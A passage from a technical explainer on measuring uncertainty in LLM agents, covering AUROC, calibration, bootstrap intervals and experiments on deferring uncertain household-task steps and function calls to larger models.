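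Someone who needs to know how many alarms will be false has to look at precision, which AUROC doesn't provide. But the area under the precision-recall curve isn't necessarily better for choosing between two scores. *Resolving power* (2023), a study of how well such measures distinguish between classifiers, notes that the two areas can disagree about which classifier is better only if the classifiers' curves cross. It also warns that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the sample is small and one class is rare, which is often when people recommend them.

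### Changing the values but not the order

AUROC, PRR, risk-coverage curves and precision-recall curves depend only on how the scores order the cases. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves that order, so it doesn't change the results. For example, if the six scores are average negative log-probabilities, the perplexities are 2.46, 1.82 and 1.22 for the failures and 2.01, 1.35 and 1.11 for the successes, which puts the cases in the same order. Perplexity and its logarithm therefore always get the same result on these metrics. Sequence probability can score differently from perplexity, because dividing the log-probability by length can reverse the order of two actions.

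### Calibration

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, among all the actions to which it assigns a probability p of being right, a fraction p are right. A calibrated estimate can still fail to separate right actions from wrong ones. Ye and colleagues give the example of a model that is right half the time and always says 50%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every failure ties with every success. Conversely, a model that gives 99% to each right action and 98% to each wrong one has an AUROC of 1, but it is badly overconfident if half its actions are wrong.

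Expected calibration error (ECE) is the most common measure of calibration. It sorts n cases into bins by their stated probability and compares the average stated probability in each bin with the actual frequency:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |actual frequency in bin m − average stated probability in bin m|

Here n_m is the number of cases in bin m. The choice of bins can change the result a lot. Suppose we read the six scores as probabilities of failure. With a single bin, the average stated probability is 0.47 and the actual failure rate is 0.5, so the ECE is 0.03. With two bins split at 0.5, it is 0.10. With ten bins of equal width, no bin holds more than one case and the ECE is 0.40. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in wide bins, and narrow bins contain too few cases to estimate a failure rate. Lin and colleagues point out that the choice of bins can even change which method scores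 best.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so it needs no bins. For the six cases it is 0.233, slightly better than the 0.25 from always stating 50%. A good Brier score requires both calibration and an ability to separate easy cases from hard ones.

Only some uncertainty scores can be read as probabilities at all. Three based on token probabilities can at least be converted to a number between 0 and 1:

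- Sequence probability becomes the probability of the whole output, exp(−SP).
- Perplexity becomes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is one divided by the perplexity.
- The maximum-token score becomes the lowest probability of any token.

For an action of ten tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, these numbers are 0.60, 0.95 and 0.95. They can't all be the chance that the action is right, and none of them has to be, because they describe the text rather than its consequences. On function calls, Ye and colleagues found that the whole-output probability tended to be too low and the geometric mean too high. Calibration can also be tested for a probability that the model gives when asked whether its action is right, but not for entropy, because an entropy of 1.5 nats doesn't correspond to any particular success rate.

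Recalibration uses labelled examples to convert a score into a probability that better matches the observed frequencies. Platt scaling, for example, fits an S-shaped curve. If the curve is strictly increasing, recalibration changes where to put the threshold but can't change which score has the best AUROC or PRR. Ye and colleagues list three methods to which this guarantee does not fully apply:

- Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls but can be flat, so it can create ties.
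- Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin, so it can reverse the order of two bins.
- Rescaling the model's token probabilities before combining them can reorder outputs of different lengths.

Ties can make a score look better than it is. Isotonic regression on the six actions would assign a failure probability of 1 to the action at 0.9, 0 to the action at 0.1 and 0.5 to the four in between. This turns the wrongly ordered pairs into ties, and the AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.78 on the data used for the fit. Lin and colleagues recalibrated the success probabilities that an agent stated while answering questions, and avoided this problem by fitting on some runs and testing on others. The calibration error fell from 0.125 to 0.028, while the AUROC changed little, from 0.591 to 0.588.

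An agent that only has to defer its most uncertain steps doesn't need calibrated scores. For example, Piatrashyn and colleagues chose the threshold that would call the larger model about five times per run. But calibration matters if the decision depends on the consequences of acting or deferring, because a ranking alone can't show whether the chance of an error is 2% or 20%.

### One AUROC for several tasks

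A measure's AUROC on a mixture of tasks can be lower than its AUROC on each task, whereas its accuracy on the mixture is the average of its accuracies on each task, weighted by the number of cases. Suppose that on one task a failure scores 0.3 and a success 0.1, and on another a failure scores 0.9 and a success 0.6. Each task has an AUROC of 1. When we pool them, the failure at 0.3 scores below the success at 0.6, so only three of the four pairs of a failure and a success are in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75.

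Pooling adds pairs in which the failure and the success come from different tasks, and these pairs have no effect on the AUROC of either task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the exact relation for runs by one model:

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

Here w is the share of failure-success pairs that come from the same task. In the example, w is 0.5, the within-task AUROC is 1 and the cross-task AUROC is 0.5. With more tasks, w shrinks quickly. If failures and successes are each spread evenly over 100 tasks, w is only 0.01. Cross-task pairs can also raise the pooled AUROC if the score is higher on harder tasks.

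A measure can score lower on a mixture of requests than on each kind alone, as it did in one test by Ye and colleagues. They used one set of requests that needed a single function call and another that needed several, with unnecessary functions available in both. They also tested the two sets combined, because a working system would usually apply one threshold to every kind of request. The average negative log-probability had an AUROC of 0.74 on each set but 0.71 on the combination, probably because near-certain tokens dilute the average in longer outputs. The sum of the negative log-probabilities had an AUROC of 0.76 on each set and 0.77 on the combination.

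### How precise the result is

An AUROC computed from a limited number of cases is an estimate, and researchers often use the bootstrap to get a confidence interval for it. They draw a new sample of the same size from the original cases, with replacement, and recompute the AUROC. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If they draw cases individually, they assume that the cases are independent.

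An agent's steps are not independent of one another. Piatrashyn and colleagues collected 2,411 steps in the household simulator, of which the judge labelled 856 wrong and 1,555 right. These form more than 1.3 million pairs of one wrong and one right step, but they came from only 100 runs. An agent stuck in a loop, like the one that kept trying to clean a knife away from the sink, can produce dozens of nearly identical wrong steps with similar scores. Drawing single steps counts each repetition as new evidence, so the interval tends to be too narrow. Drawing whole runs instead keeps each run's steps together.

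Lin and colleagues compared drawing whole runs with drawing single steps, using 300 question-answering runs that averaged 3.2 steps. The interval for the calibration error was about ±0.032 with whole runs and ±0.027 with single steps. They expect the dependence between steps to grow with the length of the run, and the household runs averaged 24 steps. For recalibrated scores, the interval roughly doubled in width when they refitted the recalibration on every new sample instead of fitting it once.

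An agent's repeated runs on the same task are not independent either. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, studied coding agents in four combinations of model and software and found a correlation of between 0.71 and 0.82 between the outcomes of different runs on the same task. If cases come in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the variance of their simple average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent cases. The largest collection in *Continue or Restart?* has about 11 runs per task and a correlation of 0.80, so with equal numbers of runs per task, the standard error of its success rate would be about three times the figure that assumes independence. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing model evaluations, cites earlier work in which correcting for repeated sampling of the same item could more than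 triple the standard error.

The safest unit to resample is the largest one within which outcomes are linked. Srinivasan and colleagues resampled whole tasks when they compared runs of the same task, but whole code repositories for the pooled AUROC, because tasks from one repository may have a lot in common.

Researchers comparing two uncertainty scores should compute both on each new sample and build the interval from the differences, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues do. Two scores often do well or badly on the same runs, so one can be clearly better even when their separate intervals overlap.

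## Fifteen measures compared on the steps of a household agent

Piatrashyn and colleagues needed a score to decide when their agent should defer to a larger model, so they began by testing fifteen. They ran Qwen3-80B, an open model from Alibaba, on 100 ALFWorld household tasks and computed all fifteen scores for the 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 graded. They then used three of the measures to control deferral in further runs. The study therefore shows how well all fifteen rank steps and how much those three help an agent finish its tasks.

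### The ranking

These are the results for scores computed at the action stage, after the model has finished reasoning:

| Measure | Outputs needed | AUROC | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy (MTE) | One | 0.710 | 0.424 |
| Sequence probability (SP) | One | 0.704 | 0.417 |
| Perplexity (PPL) | One | 0.684 | 0.399 |
| Semantic density | Several | 0.671 | 0.343 |
| Degree matrix | Several | 0.668 | 0.334 |
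| Semantic entropy | Several | 0.665 | 0.365 |
| CoCoA with MTE | Several | 0.664 | 0.363 |
| Predictive entropy | Several | 0.663 | 0.356 |
| CoCoA with SP | Several | 0.662 | 0.357 |
| CoCoA with PPL | Several | 0.628 | 0.300 |
| Sentence SAR | Several | 0.603 | 0.260 |
| Lexical similarity | Several | 0.579 | 0.219 |
| Eccentricity | Several | 0.578 | 0.218 |
| Sum of eigenvalues | Several | 0.575 | 0.213 |
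| Number of semantic sets | Several | 0.545 | 0.144 |

The three measures that need only the agent's own output ranked highest on both metrics. The other twelve require the model to generate several alternative actions at every step. The number of semantic sets is a count of the different meanings among these samples, and the sum of eigenvalues is a smoother version of that count. Eccentricity and the degree matrix measure how far apart the samples are in meaning, while lexical similarity compares their words. Semantic density and sentence SAR, which comes from Duan and colleagues' work on relevance, also use the samples' probabilities.

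CoCoA multiplies the single-output score by the average difference between that output and the samples. Here this made every score worse. MTE fell from 0.710 to 0.664, SP from 0.704 to 0.662 and perplexity from 0.684 to 0.628. This is probably because samples measure uncertainty only coarsely when the model is fairly sure of a short command. If a command has a probability of 0.9, five samples will all be that command 59% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, this rises to 95%. In most cases the samples would not distinguish the two steps, and CoCoA would score both at zero, although their token probabilities clearly differ.

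Grouping the samples by meaning made almost no difference: semantic entropy scored 0.665 and ordinary predictive entropy 0.663. Commands must match exactly, so few samples differ only in wording. Grouping may fail for a different reason in other environments. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two browsing actions are equivalent depends on the agent's goal, which standard sentence-comparison models don't take into account.

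Stated confidence was not among the fifteen measures, so the table can't show whether token probabilities predict failure better than asking the model how confident it is. Stated confidence did well in *GraphACM* (2026), a later comparison that included household tasks. It predicted task success with an average AUROC of 0.769 over three benchmarks and three models, while the best existing measure of consistency between repeated runs averaged 0.729. These figures are for whole tasks, which counted as successes if at least half of ten runs succeeded, so they can't be compared with the figures for single steps.

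### Action tokens and reasoning tokens

Piatrashyn and colleagues also computed the three single-output scores on the reasoning that the model wrote before each action:

| Score | AUROC, action | AUROC, reasoning | PRR, action | PRR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.710 | 0.596 | 0.424 | 0.168 |
| Perplexity | 0.684 | 0.616 | 0.399 | 0.193 |
| Sequence probability | 0.704 | 0.682 | 0.417 | 0.279 |

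They concluded that scores on the reasoning discriminate poorly and used only action-level scores from then on. This is consistent with the definitions, since a paragraph of reasoning can be worded in many ways, and a model's uncertainty among them has little to do with whether its next command is sensible.

But SP's AUROC hardly fell. On the reasoning it was 0.682, about the same as perplexity on the action and higher than that of any of the twelve sampling measures. SP is the average negative log-probability multiplied by the number of tokens, and the average alone reached only 0.616, so the number of tokens must account for the improvement. This suggests that the model tended to write more before a wrong step.

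The agent may write more because it is having difficulty. It may also write more at later steps because there is a longer history to discuss, and wrong steps are probably more common late in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues don't report the AUROC of the token count alone, which would help to settle this. If the count did as well as SP, the probabilities of the reasoning tokens would be adding almost nothing to the prediction.

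The PRR gives a better reason to prefer the action tokens. For SP, it was 0.417 on the action and 0.279 on the reasoning. This PRR covers only the more uncertain half of the steps, so SP on the reasoning was much worse at putting wrong steps near the top of the ranking, where an agent would defer them. Action-level scores also have a weakness, because a model that has already chosen a bad command in its reasoning may copy it out with near certainty.

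### How firm the ranking is

The gap between MTE and SP is only 0.006. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives an approximate standard error for an AUROC of A, calculated from n_w wrong and n_r right steps:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n_w − 1)(Q_1 − A²) + (n_r − 1)(Q_2 − A²)] / (n_w n_r)

Here Q_1 = A / (2 − A) approximates the chance that two random wrong steps both score above one random right step. Q_2 = 2A² / (1 + A) approximates the chance that one random wrong step scores above two random right steps. For MTE, with 856 wrong and 1,555 right steps, the standard error is about 0.011 and the 95% interval is 0.688 to 0.732. SP's 0.704 is well inside that interval.

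That calculation treats the steps as independent and looks at one score at a time. Both simplifications matter, and they work in opposite directions.

All the measures were computed on the same steps, so much of the chance variation is shared and cancels when we compare them. If two AUROC estimates have equal standard errors and a correlation of r, the standard error of their difference is √(2(1 − r)) times the standard error of either. MTE and SP use the same few tokens, so r should be high. At r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference would be 0.005. The gap between MTE and SP would then be little more than one standard error, and MTE's lead of 0.026 over perplexity would be about five.

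However, steps in the same run are not independent. Runs average 24 steps, so by the formula for the variance of an average, a correlation of 0.13 between steps in the same run would roughly double the standard errors. MTE's lead over perplexity would then be about two and a half standard errors. Its lead of 0.039 over semantic density, the best sampling measure, would be less than two standard errors if the estimates for those two measures had a correlation of 0.5.

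Piatrashyn and colleagues print no intervals for these figures, so the table supports only a rough ranking, even though it gives three decimal places. Token probabilities are clearly better than the weakest sampling measures, such as the number of semantic sets, and probably slightly better than the best ones. It is unclear whether MTE or SP is better.

### What the judge counted as wrong

An AUROC of 0.71 also depends on what counted as a mistake. The judge, GPT-5.2, received a whole run at once and labelled each step as good or bad. Its prompt gave four reasons to call a step bad, and three of them concern repetition or aimless movement. The step "repeats an action with no new benefit", returns to a place the agent has already fully explored, or is part of looping or wandering. The fourth reason is handling objects that are clearly irrelevant to the task.

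Under these rules, the judge would have marked most of the failed knife run as wrong, because the agent kept repeating the same six commands. But the original error, trying to clean the knife while standing at a countertop, doesn't clearly fit any of the four reasons. The command was new, the knife was relevant and cleaning it was the next goal, so the judge could well have marked that step right.

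The table therefore probably measures, to a large extent, how well each score detects that an agent is stuck. Piatrashyn and colleagues don't say how many of the 856 wrong steps were repetitions, so the extent is unknown. Wrong steps had higher uncertainty on the whole, which wasn't obvious in advance. Language models tend to repeat text already in their context, which could have made a repeated command very probable and its uncertainty low.

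Some of that association could come from timing. An agent can't repeat itself on its first step, so these errors come later in a run. Piatrashyn and colleagues report that the small model's uncertainty also rises over the course of an unsuccessful run. The step number alone might therefore have an AUROC well above 0.5. A few lines of code could also catch exact repetitions by comparing each command with the earlier ones, without access to token probabilities. An uncertainty score would be more valuable if it rose before the repetition started or caught mistakes that such code would miss. Separate AUROCs for repeated and new commands would show whether it does.

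The judge may also have made mistakes, and the paper reports no check of its labels against human ones. Random mistakes would make every measure look worse than it is. If a fraction α of the steps labelled wrong were really right, and a fraction β of those labelled right were really wrong, then

observed AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

With α and β both at 10%, a true AUROC of 0.76 would appear as 0.71. Random mistakes don't favour any measure, since the same factor applies to all of them, but systematic mistakes could. For example, a judge that notices repetition but overlooks new errors would favour whichever score responds most to repetition.

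### Handing uncertain steps to a larger model

The deferral test doesn't rely on the judge, because the simulator determines whether a task has succeeded. Piatrashyn and colleagues set the threshold for each measure using the 100 runs of the small model. They tried every uncertainty value that occurred in those runs and chose the one that would have brought the number of deferrals closest to five per run, or about one step in five. As a control, they built an agent that deferred at random, with a fixed probability intended to give the same number of deferrals.

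The agents then attempted 400 ALFWorld tasks. With Qwen3-80B as the small model, the results for perplexity and for random deferral were:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Large-model calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% ± 2.5 | 0 | $9.22 |
| Random deferral to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% ± 2.6 | 1,487 | $14.15 |
| Perplexity deferral to GPT-5.2 | 80.8% ± 1.1 | 1,447 | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% ± 1.9 | 9,898 | $45.21 |
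| Random deferral to Qwen3-480B | 76.0% ± 2.9 | 1,141 | $13.84 |
| Perplexity deferral to Qwen3-480B | 79.0% ± 2.3 | 1,140 | $15.39 |
| Qwen3-480B alone | 79.3% ± 2.4 | 10,425 | $52.44 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations from the bootstrap. With perplexity deferral, the agent called GPT-5.2 about 15% as often as an agent that used GPT-5.2 for every step, and it completed about as many tasks for 64% less money. It made 3.6 calls per run instead of the planned five. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to setting the threshold on runs of the small model alone, since the small model encounters different situations once a larger model has acted. They suggest adjusting the threshold during a warm-up period with deferral switched on.

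Farzaneh and Simeone, who used the method as a baseline, set the threshold differently. They put it at the median perplexity of their training steps, so half of those steps exceed it. They also tested choosing the threshold so that the agent's reward stays above a required minimum with a given probability. The agent may therefore defer much more often in one paper's "ReDAct" results than in another's.

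Perplexity deferral clearly improved on Qwen3-80B alone, by 12.5 percentage points or about four standard errors. Its 2.5-point lead over GPT-5.2 alone could be due to chance. The deviation of 1.1 points for perplexity deferral looks too small, since 400 independent runs with a success rate of 80.8% would have a standard error of about 2.0 points. On that basis, the standard error of the difference is about 2.9 points, which is larger than the lead. The small model with occasional help matched the large one, but the evidence doesn't show that it did better.

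Deferring to the large model at random raised the success rate by 8.7 points, 70% of the improvement from deferring based on perplexity. With Qwen3-480B as the large model, the share was 72%. So most of the benefit came from calling a better model some of the time, regardless of the small model's uncertainty.

Perplexity's remaining advantage with GPT-5.2 was 3.8 points, or 15 of the 400 tasks, again with a standard error of about 2.9 points if the runs are independent. A paired comparison could be more precise if both agents attempted the same tasks, but a 15-task difference would be significant at the 95% level only if their outcomes differed on fewer than about 59 tasks. If their outcomes were unrelated, they would differ on about 133.

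Piatrashyn and colleagues report that uncertainty-guided deferral beat random deferral in all eight combinations of small model, large model and environment. This consistency is better evidence than any single margin, although the combinations share tasks and models. The methods sometimes made different numbers of calls. For example, with Llama3.3-70B as the small model on ALFWorld, random deferral made about 23% fewer calls than perplexity deferral, which could explain part of random deferral's lower success rate.

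Random deferral probably works well here because a household agent caught in a loop stays there for many steps, and one sensible command from a larger model can end the loop. If each step has a 15% chance of deferral, the chance of at least one deferral within ten steps is about 80%. Precise timing would matter more in an environment where a single wrong action ruins the run.

Perplexity deferral cost slightly more than random deferral because it happened at later steps, where the history is longer. The average GPT-5.2 call had about 2,900 input tokens under perplexity deferral, compared with 2,200 under random deferral. The total saving also depends on the price of the small model. Llama3.3-70B cost $29.24 on its own, so using it with perplexity deferral to GPT-5.2 cost $30.76, only 32% less than GPT-5.2 alone.

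On the 200 MiniGrid tasks, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded 85.5% of the time and GPT-5.2 alone 99.0%. Perplexity deferral reached 95.0% with 697 calls, and random deferral 93.0% with 892. The two-point difference is only four tasks, so the reduction in calls is the more noticeable benefit. Deferral peaked early in the run and again late. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute the early peak to unfavourable starting positions.

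They found a limit to the method with Llama4-Maverick, which did poorly at MiniGrid on its own. Deferring to the larger model doubled its success rate, but the calls for help were spread much more evenly over the run. They think Llama4-Maverick was too weak at the task for its confidence to be informative.

### Good detectors and useful triggers

MTE was the best detector of wrong steps, but perplexity, which ranked third at detection, gave the best results in deferral. On MiniGrid with GPT-5.2, perplexity and SP both reached 95.0%, while MTE reached 93.0%, the same as random deferral but with fewer calls. With Qwen3-235B as the large model, perplexity reached 94.0%, MTE 93.0%, SP 91.5% and random deferral 90.0%.

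Chance could account for all these differences between measures, but there are also reasons to expect the two rankings to differ. AUROC covers every threshold, while the agent uses only one. AUROC also counts each wrong step in a loop separately, so a score that flags thirty repetitions gets thirty times the credit of a score that flags one. For the agent, one call to the larger model at the right moment may be enough to prevent the other twenty-nine. Calling the larger model on a wrong step also doesn't always help much, since it may make the same mistake or the task may already be lost.

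Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured this gap directly in *From Uncertainty to Action*. They recorded 1,864 runs by two newer open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on three benchmarks. For every step except the last, they replayed the run up to that step, intervened and let the agent finish. They tested four kinds of intervention, including having a stronger model write the next action, as in deferral. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, which show how much intervening at each step would have changed the outcome.

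They analysed the uncertainty scores on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps. A classifier that combined 14 uncertainty measures distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUROC of up to 0.73 for Gemma and 0.71 for Qwen. But the measures best at detecting failed runs were not the best at finding the steps where intervention helped. The rank correlation between performance on the two tasks was −0.12 for Gemma and −0.41 for Qwen.

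The clearest example was P(True), the probability a model gives to the word "True" when asked whether its output is correct. It was among the weakest detectors of failure for Gemma, and for Qwen its AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing. Yet it was the most consistent predictor of where an intervention would help in a failed run, across all four kinds of intervention and both models, though a weak one. When the intervention was advice based on earlier failures, the median correlation between P(True) and the benefit of intervening at each step was only 0.15.

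Interventions could also do harm. In AppWorld runs that would otherwise have succeeded, intervening at a random step lowered the average score with every kind of intervention, by up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1. Intervening at random is evidently less safe in AppWorld than the ALFWorld results suggest.

Li and colleagues also tested ReDAct as a baseline, mainly in a setting that allowed at most one intervention per run. On ALFWorld, with intervention during the run, it raised Gemma's success rate from 74.5% to 76.1% and Qwen's from 52.5% to 69.4%. A reference policy that always intervened did about as well, reaching 76.6% with Gemma and 69.0% with Qwen. On AppWorld, ReDAct made little difference. Gemma's success rate went from 69.0% to 69.4% and Qwen's from 65.5% to 64.3%.

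Their own method uses the same 14 uncertainty measures, but learns from the recorded endings how much an intervention at a given step is likely to change the outcome. It intervenes only if the predicted benefit exceeds a threshold, which they set to limit how often it disturbs successful runs. On ALFWorld it reached 82.6% with Gemma, 6.5 points more than ReDAct. With Qwen it reached 71.1%, but its 1.7-point lead over ReDAct is smaller than the standard deviation of either result.

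## One output or many: sampling-based entropy tested on function calls

On the household tasks, all twelve measures that needed extra samples ranked below the three that used only the agent's own command. But that comparison covered one model, its commands were short and fixed, and another model judged them. Function calls are a better test of whether sampling is worth the extra computation, because they are longer and a program can check them against a reference answer. Ye and colleagues tested both kinds of measure on the Berkeley function-calling tasks.

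### Eight models, one greedy output and ten samples

The eight models were four from Alibaba's Qwen family, three from Google's Gemma family and Mistral's Ministral-8B. They ranged from 0.5 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 1,000 requests that it could fulfil with the functions provided. Of these, 400 needed one call and came with one function, while 200 needed one call but came with several functions. Another 200 needed several calls, and the last 200 needed several calls and came with some irrelevant functions.

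For each request, a model generated one greedy output and ten random samples. The greedy output counted as correct if its functions and arguments matched the reference. Ye and colleagues excluded the roughly 3.4% of outputs that a program couldn't parse, because such calls would never run and so could do no damage.

The test also included 240 requests that the available function could not fulfil, so the right response was to make no call. The comparison included only the cases in which a model made a call anyway, so all of them are failures. Qwen3-4B made 37 such calls and the smallest Qwen model made 215.

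These are the AUROCs, averaged over the eight models:

| Score | Answerable requests | With unanswerable requests added |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of negative log-probabilities (G-NLL) | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Highest negative log-probability of any token | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average negative log-probability | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Predictive entropy, ten samples | 0.68 | 0.75 |
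| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.49 |

The sum over one greedy output ranks first in both columns. Predictive entropy does worse than semantic entropy on the answerable requests, possibly because Ye and colleagues' version divides by length, as the average does. Both entropy methods score low on the answerable requests, and their scores rise by 0.06 or 0.07 when the unanswerable requests are added.

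Unlike the other scores, P(True) requires the model to judge its own output. The prompt contains the request, the available functions, the ten samples as "brainstormed ideas" and the greedy output as a possible answer. Two worked examples come first, one with a right call and one with a wrong call for dividing 19 by 53. The model must then reply A for true or B for false, and the score is the probability it gives to A. P(True) is a token probability, unlike stated confidence, where the model writes a number. It takes the most computation of any score in the table, since it needs all ten samples and one more pass through the model.

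P(True) ranked calls poorly and was hard to interpret as a probability. About 75% of calls were correct when P(True) was around 0.2, 63% when it was around 0.5, and near 90% when it was around 0.8. Above that, accuracy fell again. A recalibration curve that only rises cannot fix this, because a higher P(True) sometimes goes with a lower chance of being correct.

### Where the uncertainty sits in a function call

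Ye and colleagues attribute the weak results of the sampling measures to how predictable function calls are. The prompt lists the available functions and the format allows little variation, so most tokens are nearly certain. The average token probability was 0.97 for function calls, against 0.71 when the same models answered open questions. Ten samples formed 3.4 groups on average for function calls and 6.4 for open questions.

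For example, in one wrong output, Qwen2.5-7B wrote three function calls. One looked up a country's wars and economic events between 1800 and 1900, and the other two looked up the current value of Rodin's sculptures *The Thinker* and *The Kiss*. The model added the argument year=1882 to the last call, although the function accepts only a sculpture's name and its artist.

The model had slight uncertainty at a few tokens, including "year", where the second most likely token, "specific", had a much lower probability. At another uncertain token, the alternatives were a double and a single quotation mark, which mean the same thing. All ten samples repeated the mistake and differed only in their quotation marks. Grouping them by meaning put them all in one group, so semantic entropy was zero even though the answer was wrong. Grouping them by exact text would have split them, but only because of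 the quotation marks.

The sum includes the doubt about "year", since any probability below 1 adds to it. Reading the probabilities directly has this advantage over sampling, because ten samples can't show an alternative that none of them contains.

Sampling also missed repeated mistakes in an experiment at Amazon. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, had agents make calls for tasks such as loan and body-mass calculations. As a baseline, they ran each request three times and measured whether the calls agreed. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, at least 99% of the calls flagged for disagreement were wrong, but the check caught only 44% to 45% of the wrong calls. It caught about 73% with Llama-3.1-8B and 79% with GPT-OSS-20B. Agreement was therefore weak evidence that a call was right.

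Function calls may not be special in this respect. Ye and colleagues contrast their result with question answering, where semantic entropy performs well. But Aichberger and colleagues report that G-NLL matches or beats the sampling measures on ordinary text too. (Lukas Aichberger is a joint first author of both papers.) If their result holds, near-certain tokens can't be the only reason one output is enough.

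### Grouping calls by structure and scoring fewer tokens

In the table above, two samples belonged to the same group only if their text was identical. That is too strict for calls with named arguments, because divide(numerator=19, denominator=53) and divide(denominator=53, numerator=19) do the same thing. Ye and colleagues therefore parsed each call into a syntax tree, which represents the structure of the code. They grouped two outputs together if their trees contained the same functions with the same arguments and values, regardless of argument order.

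This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.72 to 0.74 on all answerable requests, and from 0.66 to 0.69 on those that needed several calls and had no useless functions. The usual test checks whether one statement implies another, but function calls aren't statements. It performed poorly, with an AUROC of 0.60 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.75 for exact matching.

For the single-output scores, the problem was the harmless doubt about tokens such as quotation marks. Ye and colleagues dropped these and kept only what they call semantically meaningful tokens, those at which the model makes a choice that can turn a right call into a wrong one. These tokens settle:

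- whether to call a function at all, and which one
- which arguments to include, and with what values
- where to end the list of arguments or the list of calls.

A short set of rules finds the meaningful tokens without another model. The rules exclude the equals sign after an argument's name, and the later tokens of a function's name once the first token has identified the function. Ministral's output has its own format and needed separate rules, which kept 54% of the tokens.

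On all answerable requests, the mean AUROC of the sum rose from 0.76 to 0.78 with this change, but the improvement may not be real. When Ye and colleagues compared the two versions model by model, the median difference was zero. Across ten sets of tasks, including the combinations, the median difference was positive in four, negative in four and zero in two, and none of the differences was significant. The higher mean and zero median difference suggest that a few of the eight models account for most of the gain.

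The evidence is better for the calls that an agent would refuse. PRR improved on all ten sets, and on the answerable requests it rose from 0.40 to 0.44 when calculated up to 30% rejection. Calibration also improved. Ye and colleagues measured it with a version of expected calibration error that uses smoothing instead of bins, and the error of the sum fell from 0.147 to 0.091. This improvement makes sense, since the whole-output probability tends to be too low and leaving out tokens can only raise it. The error of the highest negative log-probability started lower, at 0.075, and fell to 0.053, while the error of the average hardly changed.

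Even when semantic entropy used syntax trees, the median difference favoured the plain sum on all ten sets, by about 0.02 on the answerable requests combined. The difference was significant only on the two sets that included unanswerable requests, with p-values of 0.008 and 0.039. With eight models, 0.008 is the lowest p-value this test can produce, so no result could have passed a strict correction for ten tests, which requires 0.005. The study supports the claim that ten samples have no clear advantage over one output, but it doesn't establish that one output is better.

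Sampling did do better on PRR up to 30% rejection, where semantic entropy with syntax trees beat the plain sum on all eight answerable sets. When the sum counted only the meaningful tokens, it led on seven of the ten sets, including those with unanswerable requests. An agent that refuses few calls and uses the plain sum might therefore benefit from sampling, although changing which tokens it counts would take much less computation.

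### More samples, or more varied ones

How often samples disagree depends on the number of samples and on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's choices are. At temperature T, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a wrong argument has a probability of 0.95 and its only alternative has 0.05. Ten samples then all contain the wrong argument 60% of the time. At 1.5, the alternative's probability rises to 0.12, and all ten samples are wrong 27% of the time. At 0.5, all ten are wrong 97% of the time.

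Ye and colleagues found changes in the same direction. These are the changes in the AUROC of semantic entropy with syntax trees on all answerable requests, compared with ten samples at a temperature of 1:

| Change | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | −0.05 |
| Temperature 1.5 | +0.04 |
| Temperature 2 | 0 |
| Temperature 3 | −0.01 |
| 5 samples | −0.03 |
| 20 samples | +0.02 |
| 30 samples | +0.03 |
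| 40 samples | +0.03 |

At a temperature of 1.5, semantic entropy reaches about 0.78, slightly above the plain sum and level with the sum over meaningful tokens. Higher temperatures undo the gain, probably because the samples then contain alternatives to which the model gave very little probability. Since 1.5 was the best of several settings on these same requests, the gain might be smaller on new ones. When unanswerable requests are included, semantic entropy scores 0.02 to 0.07 below both versions of the sum, even at a temperature of 1.5 or with 30 samples.

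So the weakness of sampling at the default settings is partly a matter of tuning, and a developer with enough computing power can remove most of it. But Ye and colleagues needed about 40 minutes to generate all the greedy outputs for the eight models, and three hours to generate ten samples of each.

Sampling makes most sense when a provider doesn't release token probabilities. Self-consistency, the share of samples that fall into the largest group, requires only the text of the samples. With syntax trees it reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the answerable requests, the same as semantic entropy and just 0.02 below the plain sum. (The self-consistency here concerns ten versions of one call. Consistency across whole runs is a different measure.)

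### Why the sum beats the average

On the answerable requests, the sum beat the average by 0.05. With the unanswerable requests added, its lead shrank to 0.01. The number of tokens in the output changed in a similar way as a predictor, from 0.61 to 0.49. Ye and colleagues included this baseline to check whether length alone could pass for uncertainty. A selection of their task sets, in order of how well length predicts failure, suggests that the two are connected:

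| Requests | Length | Sum | Average | Lead of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or several calls, with useless functions | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| All answerable | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.05 |
| One call, one function | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| All, with unanswerable added | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Several calls, no useless functions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.72 | −0.01 |

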